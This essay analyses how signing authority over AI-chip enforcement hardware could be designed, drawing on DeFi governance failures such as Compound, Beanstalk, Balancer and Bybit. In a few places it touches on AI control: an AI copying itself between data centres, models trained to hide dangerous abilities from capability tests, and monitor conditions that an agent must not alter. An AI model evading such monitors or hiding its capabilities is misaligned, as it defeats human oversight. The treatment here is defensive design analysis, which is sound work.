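Compound is a lending service on Ethereum that rewards users with a token called COMP, and holders of COMP vote on changes to the service. They approved one change with no opposing votes, and it took effect on 29 September 2021. The change contained a bug that let some users claim far more COMP than they were due.

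Nobody could immediately stop Compound's mistaken payments, even though the problem was visible to everyone. Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, said there were no administrator controls and that any change needed a seven-day process. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* reports his estimate that the bug could cost at most 280,000 COMP, worth about $80 million. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* (2021) explains that the delay was meant to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through.

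Leshner's limit did not hold, because anyone could call a function that moved more COMP into the faulty contract. Compound and some security researchers had known this for days and kept quiet, hoping the repair would come before anyone called the function, according to Digital Money Box's *$160M At Risk Due to Bug in DeFi Lending Protocol Compound* (2021). Somebody had called it by 3 October, exposing another 202,472.5 COMP, according to BNN Bloomberg. That brought the total at risk to about 490,000 COMP, or $160 million.

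The repair took effect on 8 October, nine days after the bug appeared. Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) reports that users had returned 163,000 COMP, another 130,000 had stayed in the contract, and about 200,000, worth roughly $60 million, were still missing.

Much of this loss came from the delay, since about 40% of the COMP at risk entered the contract during the wait. But the delay may also have prevented another mistake. Within hours of the discovery, a developer proposed switching off all COMP rewards, then withdrew the proposal a week later because it would have broken other services that relied on claiming COMP. Without a waiting period, the change might have taken effect before anyone noticed this problem.

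The original bug had been through the same slow process. A waiting period gives reviewers time to find a mistake but doesn't ensure that they look carefully.

### Beanstalk: an emergency route that was too fast

Beanstalk issued a cryptocurrency meant to keep a value of one dollar. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* describes its two ways of approving changes. An ordinary proposal had to finish its full voting period, but an emergency proposal could take effect after 24 hours if two-thirds of the voting power supported it.

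On 16 April 2022 an attacker prepared to use the emergency route. One proposal looked like a donation to Ukraine, but a complicated arrangement of contracts hid its real effect, according to *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023). The next day the attacker took out a *flash loan* of about $1 billion. A flash loan needs no security because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) reports that the money gave the attacker about 80% of the voting power. In that transaction the attacker passed the proposal, emptied the service and repaid the loan.

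Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at around $76 million. Beanstalk Farms, the development team, said in *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) that the attacker stole about $77 million of users' assets.

Beanstalk had a 24-hour waiting period, but it ran before the decisive vote, when the attacker had little voting power and the proposal looked harmless. The proposal took effect as soon as it passed. With a two-day wait after the vote, the public could have seen the approved theft before the money was taken. The team could probably have stopped it, since it managed to pause the service and shut off voting after the attack.

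Signing keys can't be borrowed through a flash loan, so the equivalent threat for chips is a thief or corrupt official who controls enough keys to approve an update for an hour. If the waiting period starts only after the last signature, an hour is not enough, because the rightful approvers have the whole period to discover the update and stop it.

### Ten minutes or thirty days

Dalrymple suggested updates every ten minutes with emergencies in mind. An AI system copying itself between data centres could do a great deal in seven days. If every update had to wait that long, receiving them every ten minutes would be useless.

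AI tools may soon be able to inspect an update within minutes, but governments will still need a waiting period to understand the findings, consult each other and agree to object. A delay also helps if the approvers are asleep or under pressure when an urgent request arrives. Feichtinger and colleagues note that long delays discourage attacks but also slow down an organisation that has to react quickly.

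One useful way to choose the length of a waiting period is to add up the time that each step of the defence would take. L2BEAT did this for the periods in which people can challenge false results, which are separate from the delays before upgrades. Its seven-day minimum allows about six days to organise a response if attackers control most of the computers that run Ethereum, plus one day to submit the challenge. L2BEAT decided that stage 1 rollups need not withstand such an extreme attack and cut their minimum to five days. For chips, the sum would include the time to analyse the update, agree on an objection and get the message to isolated sites.

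Different parts of a system can also have different delays. In *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap*, Buterin proposes letting a council replace the checker that relies on trusted hardware immediately, but making it wait 30 days before changing the other two checkers. That checker cannot approve a result by itself, so a council that corrupted it would still need a second checker to agree. A chip's designers could allow quick changes to any checker that can't permit an action alone.

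### Tightening at once and loosening later

Compound needed a fast update because its members wanted to stop payments that the contract was allowing, while Beanstalk needed a delay because its attacker wanted to make a payment that the contract had been blocking. A rule that let restrictions take effect immediately but made new permissions wait would have helped in both cases.

A device could use the same inclusion test as a tighten-only design, applying updates that pass at once and making all others wait. An authority that wanted to replace a compute cap with a capability test could add the test immediately and remove the cap after the waiting period. Immediate tightening would also prevent owners from using the week's wait to rush through a large training run.

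Even an update with no waiting period can take effect only as fast as the licences allow, so the emergency response Dalrymple has in mind also needs very short licences.

This compromise protects well against someone who wants to weaken the rules, but it lets someone who wants to stop other people's work do so quickly. A captured authority could claim that a dangerous AI system had escaped and ban all computation on Monday morning. Lifting the ban would count as loosening, so an honest authority that regained control the same day would have to wait until the following Monday to lift it. If the attacker still had working keys, they could impose another ban that afternoon.

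Rollups that can be paused in an emergency have faced the same problem. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* describes how Scroll lets a small group pause the system indefinitely. Restarting it used to require a majority of Scroll's security council, so a minority could have kept it stopped. Scroll therefore gave a minority of the council the power to end a pause. L2BEAT suggests making pauses expire automatically as an alternative.

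Expiry works well for chips, but it is hard to choose how long an emergency restriction should last. In the earlier example, the permanent repair arrives on day 21. A restriction that expired after three days would leave the flaw open again for 18 days, while one that lasted 21 days would let a thief shut the chips down for three weeks. Designers could limit the damage by setting a fixed minimum below which emergency restrictions can't lower a cap, and by requiring a gap between restrictions.

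They could also let an authority return to the previous ruleset without waiting, because that ruleset had already been through public inspection. This would quickly reverse an update that responded to a false emergency or contained a typing error. However, a captured authority could use the same shortcut to lift a genuine restriction and reopen a known loophole, so the shortcut should not be available when the restriction fixes a proven flaw.

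Another defence is to make the device verify the emergency itself. OP Labs' *The Endgame for Decentralization in the OP Ecosystem is Stage 2* quotes Buterin's original criteria for stage 2, which would give a security council temporary control if the checker accepted two contradictory results, or if nobody submitted a valid proof for seven days. A chip could apply the contradiction test. If its checker accepted a proof that 0 = 1, that would show the checker was broken, without relying on anyone's announcement. But the device should then skip the wait only for updates that tighten the rules. Otherwise, an attacker who found such a proof could use it to install a looser ruleset immediately.

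The seven-day test would not work on a chip. Anyone may be able to submit a proof to a rollup, so a week without a valid proof suggests that the checker is stuck. A chip receives proofs only from its owner, who could fake an emergency by submitting nothing for a week.

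## How many parties should have to approve an update?

A waiting period gives people time to stop a bad update that the approvers have already signed. Requiring more signatures makes a bad update harder to approve. But an approver whose signature is required can hold up an urgent repair, so requiring more signatures is not always safer.

### How a device counts signatures

Under *k-of-n approval*, an update needs valid signatures from at least k of n named approvers. In Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode, a short function checks the signatures against a table of approvers and their public keys. It accepts the update once it has counted valid signatures from k different approvers, and rejects the update if it checks every signature without reaching k.

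The function counts names in a table, so someone who holds the keys for three names has three votes. It also cannot record an objection, so an approver who opposes an update looks the same as one who has lost a key or is still reading the file.

Signatures on an abandoned update can also be misused later. Suppose an update falls one signature short in January and the approvers drop it. A thief who steals a key in June from an approver who didn't sign could add the missing signature, unless the device has since installed a higher version. The approvers could prevent this by signing an expiry date together with the hash.

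### Capture and blockage

If an update needs approval from k of n parties, an attacker who captures k of them can approve anything. If n − k + 1 parties refuse to sign, or cannot, no update can be approved, including repairs. When three of five must approve, for example, an attacker can force an update through by capturing three parties, and any three can block one by not signing.

Suppose that at a given moment each approver has an independent probability c of being under an attacker's control and an independent probability r of refusing. Then

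P(capture) = Σ C(n, i) cⁱ (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

P(blockage) = Σ C(n, i) rⁱ (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = n − k + 1 to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i approvers out of n. For three of five, with c and r both at 10%, either sum is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%.

| Signatures needed | Chance of capture | Chance of blockage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
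| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.046% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The 10% figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Each extra required signature makes capture much less likely and blockage much more likely.

If capture and blockage do equal harm, three of five is the best choice here. Requiring four of five is better if capture does more than 9 times as much harm as blockage, and requiring all five is best only if it does more than 729 times as much. Someone who fears capture above all might accept a ratio that high, but blockage might do nearly as much harm as capture if the blocked update would have fixed a loophole that allows dangerous training.

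Adding approvers makes failure less likely under a majority rule. When five of nine must sign, the chance of either failure falls to about 0.09%, roughly a tenth of the figure for three of five. Under a unanimous rule, adding approvers makes blockage more likely, and the chance rises to 61% when all nine must sign.

Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, study a similar trade-off for someone who protects bitcoin with several keys, and who could lose the money to a thief or lose access to it. They treat the threshold as a fraction, τ = k/n. The owner's chance of having enough keys is 1 − aτ²/2 and the thief's is 1 − bτ²/2, so a larger a or b means that the chance falls faster as the threshold rises. The threshold with the lowest expected loss is

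τ* = √((b − a)/(ab)).

With a = 1 and b = 2.5, which they use as an illustration, this comes to about 0.77, or roughly four of five.

Ray and Saraswathi conclude that an owner whose keys are better protected should choose a higher threshold. This follows from the curves they assume, in which better protection makes each further signature a bigger obstacle to a thief. The binomial formulas instead favor a lower threshold when protection improves. If approvers cut their chance of capture from 10% to 5%, requiring four of five approvals is better than requiring three only when capture does at least 65 times as much harm as blockage, up from nine times. The binomial result seems more relevant to chips because it starts from the risk to each approver.

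In both models, more reliable signers justify a higher threshold. If each signer's chance of refusing falls to 5% while the chance of capture stays at 10%, requiring four of five signers is already better than requiring three once capture does about 2.6 times as much harm as a blocked update. Backup keys and staff who can answer urgent requests at night therefore strengthen the case for a higher threshold.

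Ray and Saraswathi also find that the best threshold usually falls over time, because people lose keys. A chip could similarly require four signatures at first, then three if a year passed without a valid update. Updates could then resume even if two of the five approvers had disappeared. But three approvers could also force through a change that the other two opposed by refusing to sign any other update for a year.

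### A design in which everyone must agree

The most detailed proposal for an authority made up of states comes from Aarne and Petrie. It has three rules:

- All approvers must sign each new ruleset. They would be a small number of major states or blocs, whose public keys go into the guarantee processor during assembly.
- Each ruleset has an expiry date, for example three months after its release. Once that date passes, the device locks or falls back to a restrictive baseline ruleset.
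- A smaller group of approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current ruleset.

The rules are therefore hard to change but fairly easy to keep. Based on the 10% figures, five approvers would fail to agree on a new ruleset 41% of the time. If any three of them could extend the old ruleset, they would fail to extend it only 0.86% of the time, so most disagreements would delay a change without shutting anything down.

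Smaller states might see little reason to join a system that a few powers control. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting them share one signature as a bloc. The bloc would need its own voting rule, and anyone who gained control of enough members would control the signature.

Unanimity also lets the approver with the highest tolerance for risk decide when the rules become stricter. Suppose five states are considering a new restriction, and each would accept it if the risk of a catastrophe without it were high enough. Their minimum thresholds are 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. If three signatures were enough, the restriction would pass once the evidence pointed to a 5% risk, but unanimity would require 30%. Adding a sixth state could raise that threshold but not lower it.

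Larger groups are also slower, which Aarne and Petrie consider a problem when AI is developing so quickly. If every approver must agree and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing a justified rule, five approvers pass it 59% of the time, ten 35% and twenty 12%.

If updates need unanimous approval, the most cautious state can block any proposal to loosen a rule. Unanimity protects whatever rules are already in force, so it makes the system safe only if the first ruleset was strict enough. This is awkward for designers who want to start with permissive rules.

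### When the rules are about to expire

The power to extend the rules could be abused in two ways. Some approvers could secretly extend the old rules after agreeing to stricter ones, or refuse any extension until the others meet their demands. If an extension needs e of n signatures, the first abuse takes e conspirators and the second takes n − e + 1. These numbers add up to n + 1, so making one abuse harder makes the other easier. With five states as approvers and a majority rule, each abuse takes three states. Aarne and Petrie add that some people might welcome the power to refuse an extension, since a group of states could use it to insist on a fairer share of AI's benefits or on greater safety.

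Secret extensions are the easier problem to solve. Attestation would expose them on any chip that inspectors can reach, and the protected signing devices suggested by Aarne and Petrie could prevent them by refusing to sign conflicting rulesets.

How well this works depends on how many approvers would have to sign both a new ruleset and an extension of the old one. If there are n approvers, and the new ruleset needs k signatures and the extension needs e, at least k + e − n approvers must sign both before the two rulesets can be in use together. Under Aarne and Petrie's design, k equals n, so everyone who secretly extends the old rules has also signed the new ones. A signing device that reliably prevented approvers from signing both would stop the abuse even if an extension needed only one signature. With that threshold, approvers could extort someone by withholding an extension only if all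 of them refused to sign.

Suppose new rules need approval from three of five parties, and extending the old rules needs approval from two. Three parties could then adopt a new ruleset while the other two extended the old one, with no party signing both. To prevent this, the two thresholds need to add up to more than the total number of parties.

The weak point is that each state would presumably keep its signing device in its own building, where it could try to extract the key. A state might also sign a ten-year extension before talks on a new ruleset began. Its device would then not sign the new rules, which would at least make the other states suspicious, but the old rules could still stay in force for ten more years. The fixed root should therefore limit how long an extension can last.

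Publicity could help even if a state defeated its signing device. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recommends recording every licence and enforcement action in a tamper-evident log that outsiders can audit. Chips could also accept an extension only with proof that the extension was in such a log. A state could still sign two rulesets, but it could not hide the second. The chips would need a regular supply of log entries, and whoever ran the log could block an extension by leaving it out, so it would be better to have several logs and let chips accept an entry in any of them.

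### Voting by supermajority

States could vote on updates instead of requiring every approver to agree. An update would pass with k of n votes, and some states could have more votes than others. Aarne and Petrie think that even some large multinational companies might have enough influence to negotiate a vote.

Voting stops a single risk-tolerant state from blocking a restriction, but it also lets the other states combine against one member. A permanent ban on rules that single out one state would help, but Aarne and Petrie see no clear way to express it precisely enough for a device to enforce.

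A major state would therefore want enough votes to block any update on its own. If an update needs k of n votes, blocking it takes n − k + 1. Aarne and Petrie give the figure as n − k, but that would leave the other states with k votes, enough to pass the update. If an update needs 67 of 100 votes, a veto takes 34, so at most two states can have one. For five states to have a veto each, the threshold must be at least 81. At 81, each veto takes 20 votes, so those five states would hold all 100.

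A voting system that satisfied all the major powers would thus nearly require unanimity among them. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to bargain for such a system, so they concentrate on the unanimous design.

One argument for letting a supermajority overrule a single state is that it would limit the concentration of power. States might agree to this if they were unsure which of them would be in the minority. But the United States and China know that they lead in AI, so they have good reason to expect that others would want to restrain them.

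### The case for accepting vetoes

Aarne and Petrie also consider no longer trying to prevent hostage-taking at expiry. If every approver had to agree to an extension, advanced AI development could continue only while all the major powers consented. They suggest that people could see this requirement as justified, because such development could affect the whole world and perhaps threaten human survival.

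Requiring every party to approve an extension of the current rules would shift leverage from risk-tolerant states to cautious ones. When extensions are easy, a risk-tolerant state can refuse a new restriction and the old rules continue. Under a unanimity requirement, a cautious state could refuse the extension, and the chips would stop working.

The idea is more practical if the chips used for AI research are separate from those that run finished models, especially in critical systems. The veto would then apply only to the research chips. The other chips could fall back to a baseline ruleset that lets them keep running existing models but not develop new ones. Without that separation, a dispute about research could shut down an AI system that a hospital depends on.

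*The Open-Weight Paradox* compares shared control of chips to permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon until several authorised people agree. The comparison only partly supports vetoes. Nobody can use the weapon if the keyholders fail to agree, which is usually safe, but a failure to agree on a repair may leave a loophole open or a fleet of chips idle, depending on what happens at expiry.

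A device also cannot detect whether a state has refused for a safety reason, such as fear of an accident, or for leverage, such as to win a trade concession. A veto would also not affect older chips that lack enforcement hardware. While many older chips remained in use, stopping the new ones would hurt the states that had adopted them and help any state that had kept a large stock of old ones. Accepting vetoes therefore makes more sense late in the transition to enforcement hardware than at the start.

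### Different thresholds for different decisions

The approval threshold can vary by decision, with a supermajority for whole-system updates and a smaller majority for settings within a range. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that different kinds of update could need approval from different groups or depend on other conditions.

The device must determine the type of each update from its contents. If it relied on a label, three approvers could send a full firmware replacement labeled as a settings change. A settings file should therefore contain only numbers, and the fixed root should check each one against its permitted minimum and maximum. The width of that range matters as much as the approval threshold. If the compute cap can move between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, the smaller majority can raise it a hundredfold without the supermajority's consent.

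Five approvers might use thresholds like these:

| Decision | Signatures needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the cap within its range | 3 of 5 | Speed matters, and the minimum limits the harm |
| Raise the cap within its range | 4 of 5 | A mistake could permit dangerous training |
| Replace the firmware | 4 of 5 | New code could change anything, but unanimity would block too many repairs |
| Extend the current ruleset | 3 of 5 | If two were enough, they could keep an old cap alive after the other three had lowered it |

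A lower threshold for bug fixes is harder to set, because the device cannot distinguish some of them from a deliberate loosening of the rules. If a small group of engineers could approve "technical" updates on their own, they could also change policy.

Licences raise a different issue, because withholding a licence can do as much damage as granting one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a device running. Disabling someone's chips would then require all of those states to refuse, which protects owners well.

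However, if one state's signature is enough, that state can keep issuing licences that accept an old version, which amounts to a secret extension by a single approver. Designers could avoid this by separating the licence's two functions, so that one signature keeps a chip running but a larger group sets the minimum version.

### When several signers make the same mistake

The binomial formulas assume that approvers fail independently, but one attack can reach several of them at once. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) catalogues 72 security incidents at bridges, which are services that move tokens between blockchains. In 11 of the incidents, attackers took enough signing keys to approve a withdrawal, and the losses came to about $1.1 billion. The Ronin bridge required signatures from five of its nine keys, and one attacker had five. If each key had carried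 an independent 10% risk of theft, the chance of losing five or more would have been about one in 1,100.

Signers can also all fail at once even if nobody steals their keys. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit (Communications of the ACM, *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*). The FBI attributes the theft to North Korea (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025). At least three people had to approve each transfer from the wallet (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, 2025). According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, they were all Bybit employees and relied on the same outside company's signing platform.

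The attackers had compromised that platform's interface, so the signers saw what looked like a routine transfer. They actually approved a replacement for the program that controlled the wallet, and the new program gave the attackers control of the money. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) points out that nobody broke the cryptography. The wallet received enough genuine signatures and worked as designed.

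This closely parallels a malicious firmware update that passes every signature check on enforcement hardware. The wallet's program had been through a security audit, but the interface where people approved changes had not, according to *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026). The signers had separate hardware devices, but Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, a company that helped investigate, told *Communications of the ACM* that they had not verified the full details on them before approving.

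Bybit's loss was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record until October 2026, when a breach at the exchange Binance had an estimated impact of $6.3 billion (Banerjee, Reggiori Wilkes and colleagues, 2026, *Where Binance's $6.3 billion breach ranks in crypto's biggest hacks and heists*). Binance has not disclosed enough about its signing system to show whether a particular approval scheme would have prevented the breach, according to *Release-Bound Withdrawal Authorization for Bitcoin Custody* (2026).

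Suppose each of three signers has a one-in-ten chance of missing a malicious change. If they check it independently, all three miss it about one time in a thousand. But if they rely only on the same false description, the second and third add almost no protection.

The same effect undermines high thresholds for chips. Add to the earlier example a 1% chance that one attack captures all five approvers together.

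| Signatures needed | Capture, independent risks only | Capture, with a 1% joint risk | Blockage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 1.8% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 1.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% | 41% |

When the joint risk is included, requiring five signatures instead of four lowers the chance of capture by only a twentieth but makes blockage five times as likely. Reducing the joint risk would help far more than adding a signature.

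### What independence would require

Ahmadvand and colleagues judge how independent a bridge's signers are by whether they share an organisation, an infrastructure account, an upstream provider or the software that reads the blockchain. They score the bridge on the worst of these. A bridge signed by five companies that all get their data from the same provider therefore scores badly, even if the companies are separate in every other way.

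The parties that approve updates to AI chips would need to answer to different governments or institutions. If five ministries in one country each held a key, a single leader could order all of them to sign. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that no government, vendor or regulator should have sole control, and that civil society groups should have formal seats on the oversight body and access to its logs.

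The approvers would also need separate software. If the source code is public, each approver can build the firmware file with its own tools and compare the file's hash with the one it has been asked to sign. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) suggests that chip owners could build updates from open source code in this way. A matching hash shows that the file came from the published code, but not that the code is harmless.

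Each approver therefore also has to work out what the update would do, using a computer that the others do not share. *Intent-Bound Authorization* proposes something similar for withdrawals from cryptocurrency exchanges. Independent signers work out the effects of the exact data they are about to sign, and riskier operations, such as replacing a wallet's program, go through a separate procedure. For a chip, the approver's computer could list the training runs that the new ruleset would newly permit or block. The approvers' signing devices also need to come from more than one manufacturer. Otherwise, a flaw like the one in Infineon's cryptographic library could put every key at risk.

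Separate information is probably the hardest to arrange. In seven of the incidents that Ahmadvand and colleagues catalogue, attackers got signers to accept a false report of what had happened on another blockchain, and the losses came to $318 million. Approvers could make a similar mistake if they all acted on one false report that a dangerous AI system had escaped. Each approver would need its own evidence and experts. Approvers should also avoid relying on the same AI model to review updates, because if it missed a flaw for one of them, it would probably miss it for all.

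Approvers will unavoidably share some dependencies, but designers can allow for this when they choose the number of approvers, n, and the number who must approve an update, k. Let g be the size of the largest group that a single failure could affect. k must be greater than g so that the group cannot approve an update alone if it is compromised. k can be at most n − g so that the remaining approvers can still pass updates if the group is unavailable. Both conditions can hold only if n is at least 2g + 1. For example, if the largest such group is three approvers who use the same signing software, there must be at least seven approvers, and with exactly seven, k must be four.

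This calculation requires knowing what the approvers share, which cannot be learned from their signatures. Ahmadvand and colleagues use blockchain records to identify these connections where possible and otherwise rely on statements from the operators. They give a low score to signers they cannot identify. A treaty could similarly count approvers as one group until they show that they are separate.

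Rival states are the least likely to share suppliers or take orders from the same person, so including them as approvers protects well against joint capture. They are also the most likely to reject each other's proposals. If rivalry raised each approver's chance of refusing from 10% to 20%, a rule requiring four of five approvals would block 26% of updates instead of 8%.

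## Which parts should be fixed and which left open to change?

Deadlocks and captures both do less damage if some limits lie beyond the reach of any update. A designer can fix the outer limits of a device's rules and leave everything between them open to change. An upper limit, or *ceiling*, stops the update authority from permitting too much, and a baseline ruleset stops it from permitting too little. In the notation used for tighten-only updates,

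Baseline ⊆ Allow(*R*) ⊆ Ceiling

for the rules *R* that the device enforces at any time.

The fixed root can guarantee this without comparing rulesets. It permits anything in the baseline, refuses anything above the ceiling, and applies the current ruleset only to what lies between. The device therefore still stops at the ceiling if a thief installs a ruleset that permits everything, and the baseline still works if the ruleset permits nothing. Unlike on a tighten-only device, the authority can also loosen an over-strict rule, as long as the correction stays below the ceiling.

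### A floor that no update can remove

Petrie and colleagues compare a baseline ruleset to a bill of rights. If it allowed all computation on small clusters of chips, the guarantee processors would have to verify that a cluster is small and that its outside connection is too slow for it to work as part of a larger one. Petrie and colleagues argue that restricting computation on small clusters is mostly futile, because a determined person can always find a few unrestricted chips.

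If the hardware allowed workloads that an authority had signed as safe, most chips that run finished models might never need a licence. But nobody could withdraw the signature, and people may not learn how dangerous a model is until long after its release. A state that could sign workloads by itself could also exempt its own projects from an international agreement.

A generous baseline would make disagreements among approvers less serious. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if the baseline allowed most uses other than AI research, a device might not need a separate procedure for extending expired rules. States might also accept being outvoted, since they could let the new ruleset lapse and fall back on the baseline. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept this for long, because it would have to give up the most advanced AI research.

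The baseline's size is hard to choose because, according to Petrie and Aarne, one that is too high limits what the rules can achieve and one that is too low is almost the same as having none. If the baseline allowed clusters of up to 64 H100s, the largest would have about 5 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with 2.5 trillion parameters at two bytes each. A hospital could keep using a very large model on such a cluster, but a company could not use it to serve millions of customers.

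In a year of training at a third of full speed, the same cluster would perform about 6.7 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of a 10^26 cap. But if developers need 180 times less compute for the same result after five years, as Epoch AI's estimate implies, that year of training would achieve what took about 1.2 × 10^26 operations at the time of sale, so the baseline would allow roughly what the cap was meant to prevent. This matters little if people can buy the same computing power in unrestricted chips by then, and much more if enforcement hardware has become universal.

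Petrie and Aarne also mention a baseline that slows the chip down, which would avoid the need to measure clusters. But it would restrain small owners much more than large ones. At 1% of normal speed, 100,000 H100s could still do as much work as 1,000 at full speed.

A permanent baseline also makes its bugs permanent. Suppose a bug let 64,000 connected chips pass as 1,000 separate clusters. Later rulesets would not help, because an owner could return to the baseline by letting the current ruleset expire. A flaw in the baseline would therefore let owners get around every later ruleset, which is a strong reason to keep the baseline small and simple.

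### A ceiling that no permission can exceed

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, study a similar problem with AI agents that go on learning and acquiring tools after a user has given them permissions. At the start, the user fixes a ceiling *B*, the set of all effects the agent may ever have under that grant. If the system later proposes a set of permissions, the agent receives only the part that lies inside the ceiling:

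active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ *B*.

The system can remove permissions freely but can add them only on specified evidence, such as passed tests. Only a new grant from the user can change *B*. Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent's protected effects stay within the ceiling under four conditions:

- A monitor examines every protected action.
- The monitor never underestimates what an action will do.
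- Any permissions that the agent passes on also stay within the ceiling.
- The agent cannot alter the monitor.

The second condition is the hardest for an AI chip to meet, because a captured authority could replace a FLOP counter in ordinary firmware. The root therefore needs its own counter, which may overcount but must never undercount. It could assume that every chip in a training run always works at top speed. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, and ordinary training might achieve a sixth of that, so this counter would overcount about sixfold. The designer could set the ceiling six times higher, but a developer who used 8-bit arithmetic very efficiently would then get more work done before reaching it.

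Zhang and Zhang warn that if an agent can produce the evidence for its own promotion, an attacker who controls the agent can produce it too, so the only firm guarantee is the ceiling. A capability test on a chip has the same weakness. An authority might let runs exceed the usual cap if the model shows no dangerous abilities, but an owner could train the model to hide them. The ceiling therefore has to be acceptable even if owners learn to fool every test.

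Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, put a ceiling over a vote. People affected by an AI agent contribute to a fund for running it or a fund for halting it. Each side's support is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, which favours numbers over wealth. In their example, five supporters give 4 each and one opponent gives 36. The supporters' side scores (5 × 2)² = 100 and the opponent's scores 36, so the agent may run even though the opponent gave more money. Net support then buys computing power, which a signed licence releases on the hardware:

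compute released = min(Γ, ρ(net support)),

where ρ converts support into compute and Γ is a safety ceiling that no contribution can raise.

However, somebody outside the vote certifies Γ. Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from what the vote should decide, so protection against those dangers depends entirely on the certifier. Anyone who gained control of the certifier could change the ceiling, even though the voters cannot. Storing the ceiling in a chip's read-only memory removes that risk, but it leaves the decision with whoever set the number before manufacture.

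### Balancer: a power that expired too soon

Designers can settle some limits after manufacture. An authority can start with broad powers and give them up as confidence grows, or lose them on a fixed date. The second approach had an expensive test in November 2025.

Balancer is a cryptocurrency trading service that keeps users' money in pools controlled by smart contracts. For the first three months after its second version launched in 2021, the team could pause the core contracts. After that, according to Balancer's *Emergency Pause*, nobody could stop them. Later types of pool usually had a six-month pause window. Balancer's *Vault Constants (defined in code)* explains that such limits exist because nobody can be sure the people in charge will never be compromised.

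In 2023 attackers stole money from one type of Balancer pool. *Payload PR*, a proposal put to Balancer's members in 2024, says that pausing the affected pools would have prevented all the losses. The window for pausing the fifth version of Balancer's "composable stable" pools had expired, and nobody could reopen it. The proposal therefore introduced a sixth version with a four-year window for pausing. It would stop people from creating new fifth-version pools but let them keep money in existing ones.

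On 3 November 2025, attackers drained more than $100 million from Balancer pools on nine blockchain networks, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) quotes an estimate of $128 million. The flaw was a rounding error. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), whose company had audited earlier Balancer code, explain that the contract always rounded certain amounts down. This normally made no noticeable difference, but the attackers first pushed a pool's balances close to zero, so that rounding turned an amount of 17.99 units into 17. They exploited this rounding many times in one transaction.

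In a statement quoted in FXStreet's *DeFi platforms face scrutiny after 120 million Balancer hack* (2025), Balancer confirmed that many of the old pools "were outside the pause window", so it could not pause them. ForkLog reports that the fifth version suffered most, while an automatic system paused the sixth version and prevented heavy losses there. Rekt's *Balancer* places that pause about 21 minutes after the first alert. Pausing the older pools would probably have saved some of their money too, but perhaps not most of it, since trackers were already reporting around $100 million in losses soon after the attack began.

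The flaw had been in the code for about four years and, according to Brener and colleagues, entered this type of pool on 20 September 2021. Trail of Bits reported a related rounding problem that October but could not tell whether anyone could exploit it. Even a four-year window starting on 20 September 2021 would have closed six weeks before the theft. Any expiry date is a guess about how long serious flaws can stay hidden, and Balancer now calls its original guess of three months "hopelessly naive in retrospect".

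Balancer's third version lets its team pause the system during a four-year window, which matches the version's maximum expected life. If the team pauses it just before the window closes, the pause can last another six months while developers work on a repair. Users can withdraw their money during any pause, and no authority can prevent it. This minimum guarantee exists in working software, but it took more than one attempt. The second version's documentation also said that users could always withdraw, but the newer documentation says that a compromised authority could have locked their money in.

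Other organisations recovered part of the loss because they had kept powers that Balancer had given up. CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* reports that StakeWise, which issues one of the stolen tokens, destroyed about $19 million worth of them in the attackers' wallets. Berachain, one of the affected networks, stopped running to keep the attackers from moving the money.

### Which powers to give up first

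Balancer gave up the power to stop trades, which is a power to tighten the rules. For hardware meant to prevent dangerous AI training, it would be safer to let the power to loosen the rules lapse first. The authority could then still close a loophole found in the fourth year. An owner who mainly fears government control would want the opposite order.

A power can also lapse unless its holder regularly shows that they are still paying attention. Lido, a service that earns interest on people's ether, has used two arrangements for pausing its contracts. *GateSeal* lets a named committee impose a pause of fixed length, and the committee's power expires on a set date. *Circuit Breaker* requires each holder of the power to send a "heartbeat", a practice message, at least once a year or lose the power. For chips, a yearly heartbeat would remove approvers who had lost their keys, but not someone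 who had stolen a key, since they could send the message too.

An authority can lower a ceiling permanently in small steps. Suppose a chip has seven antifuses, and each one the authority burns halves the ceiling. If the root allows one burn every eight months, the ceiling can fall as fast as training methods improve, by Epoch AI's central estimate. Seven burns would reduce it to 1/128 of its original level. A captured authority could burn antifuses unnecessarily, but only one every eight months, and the baseline would remain in place.

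### Limiting what an update can express

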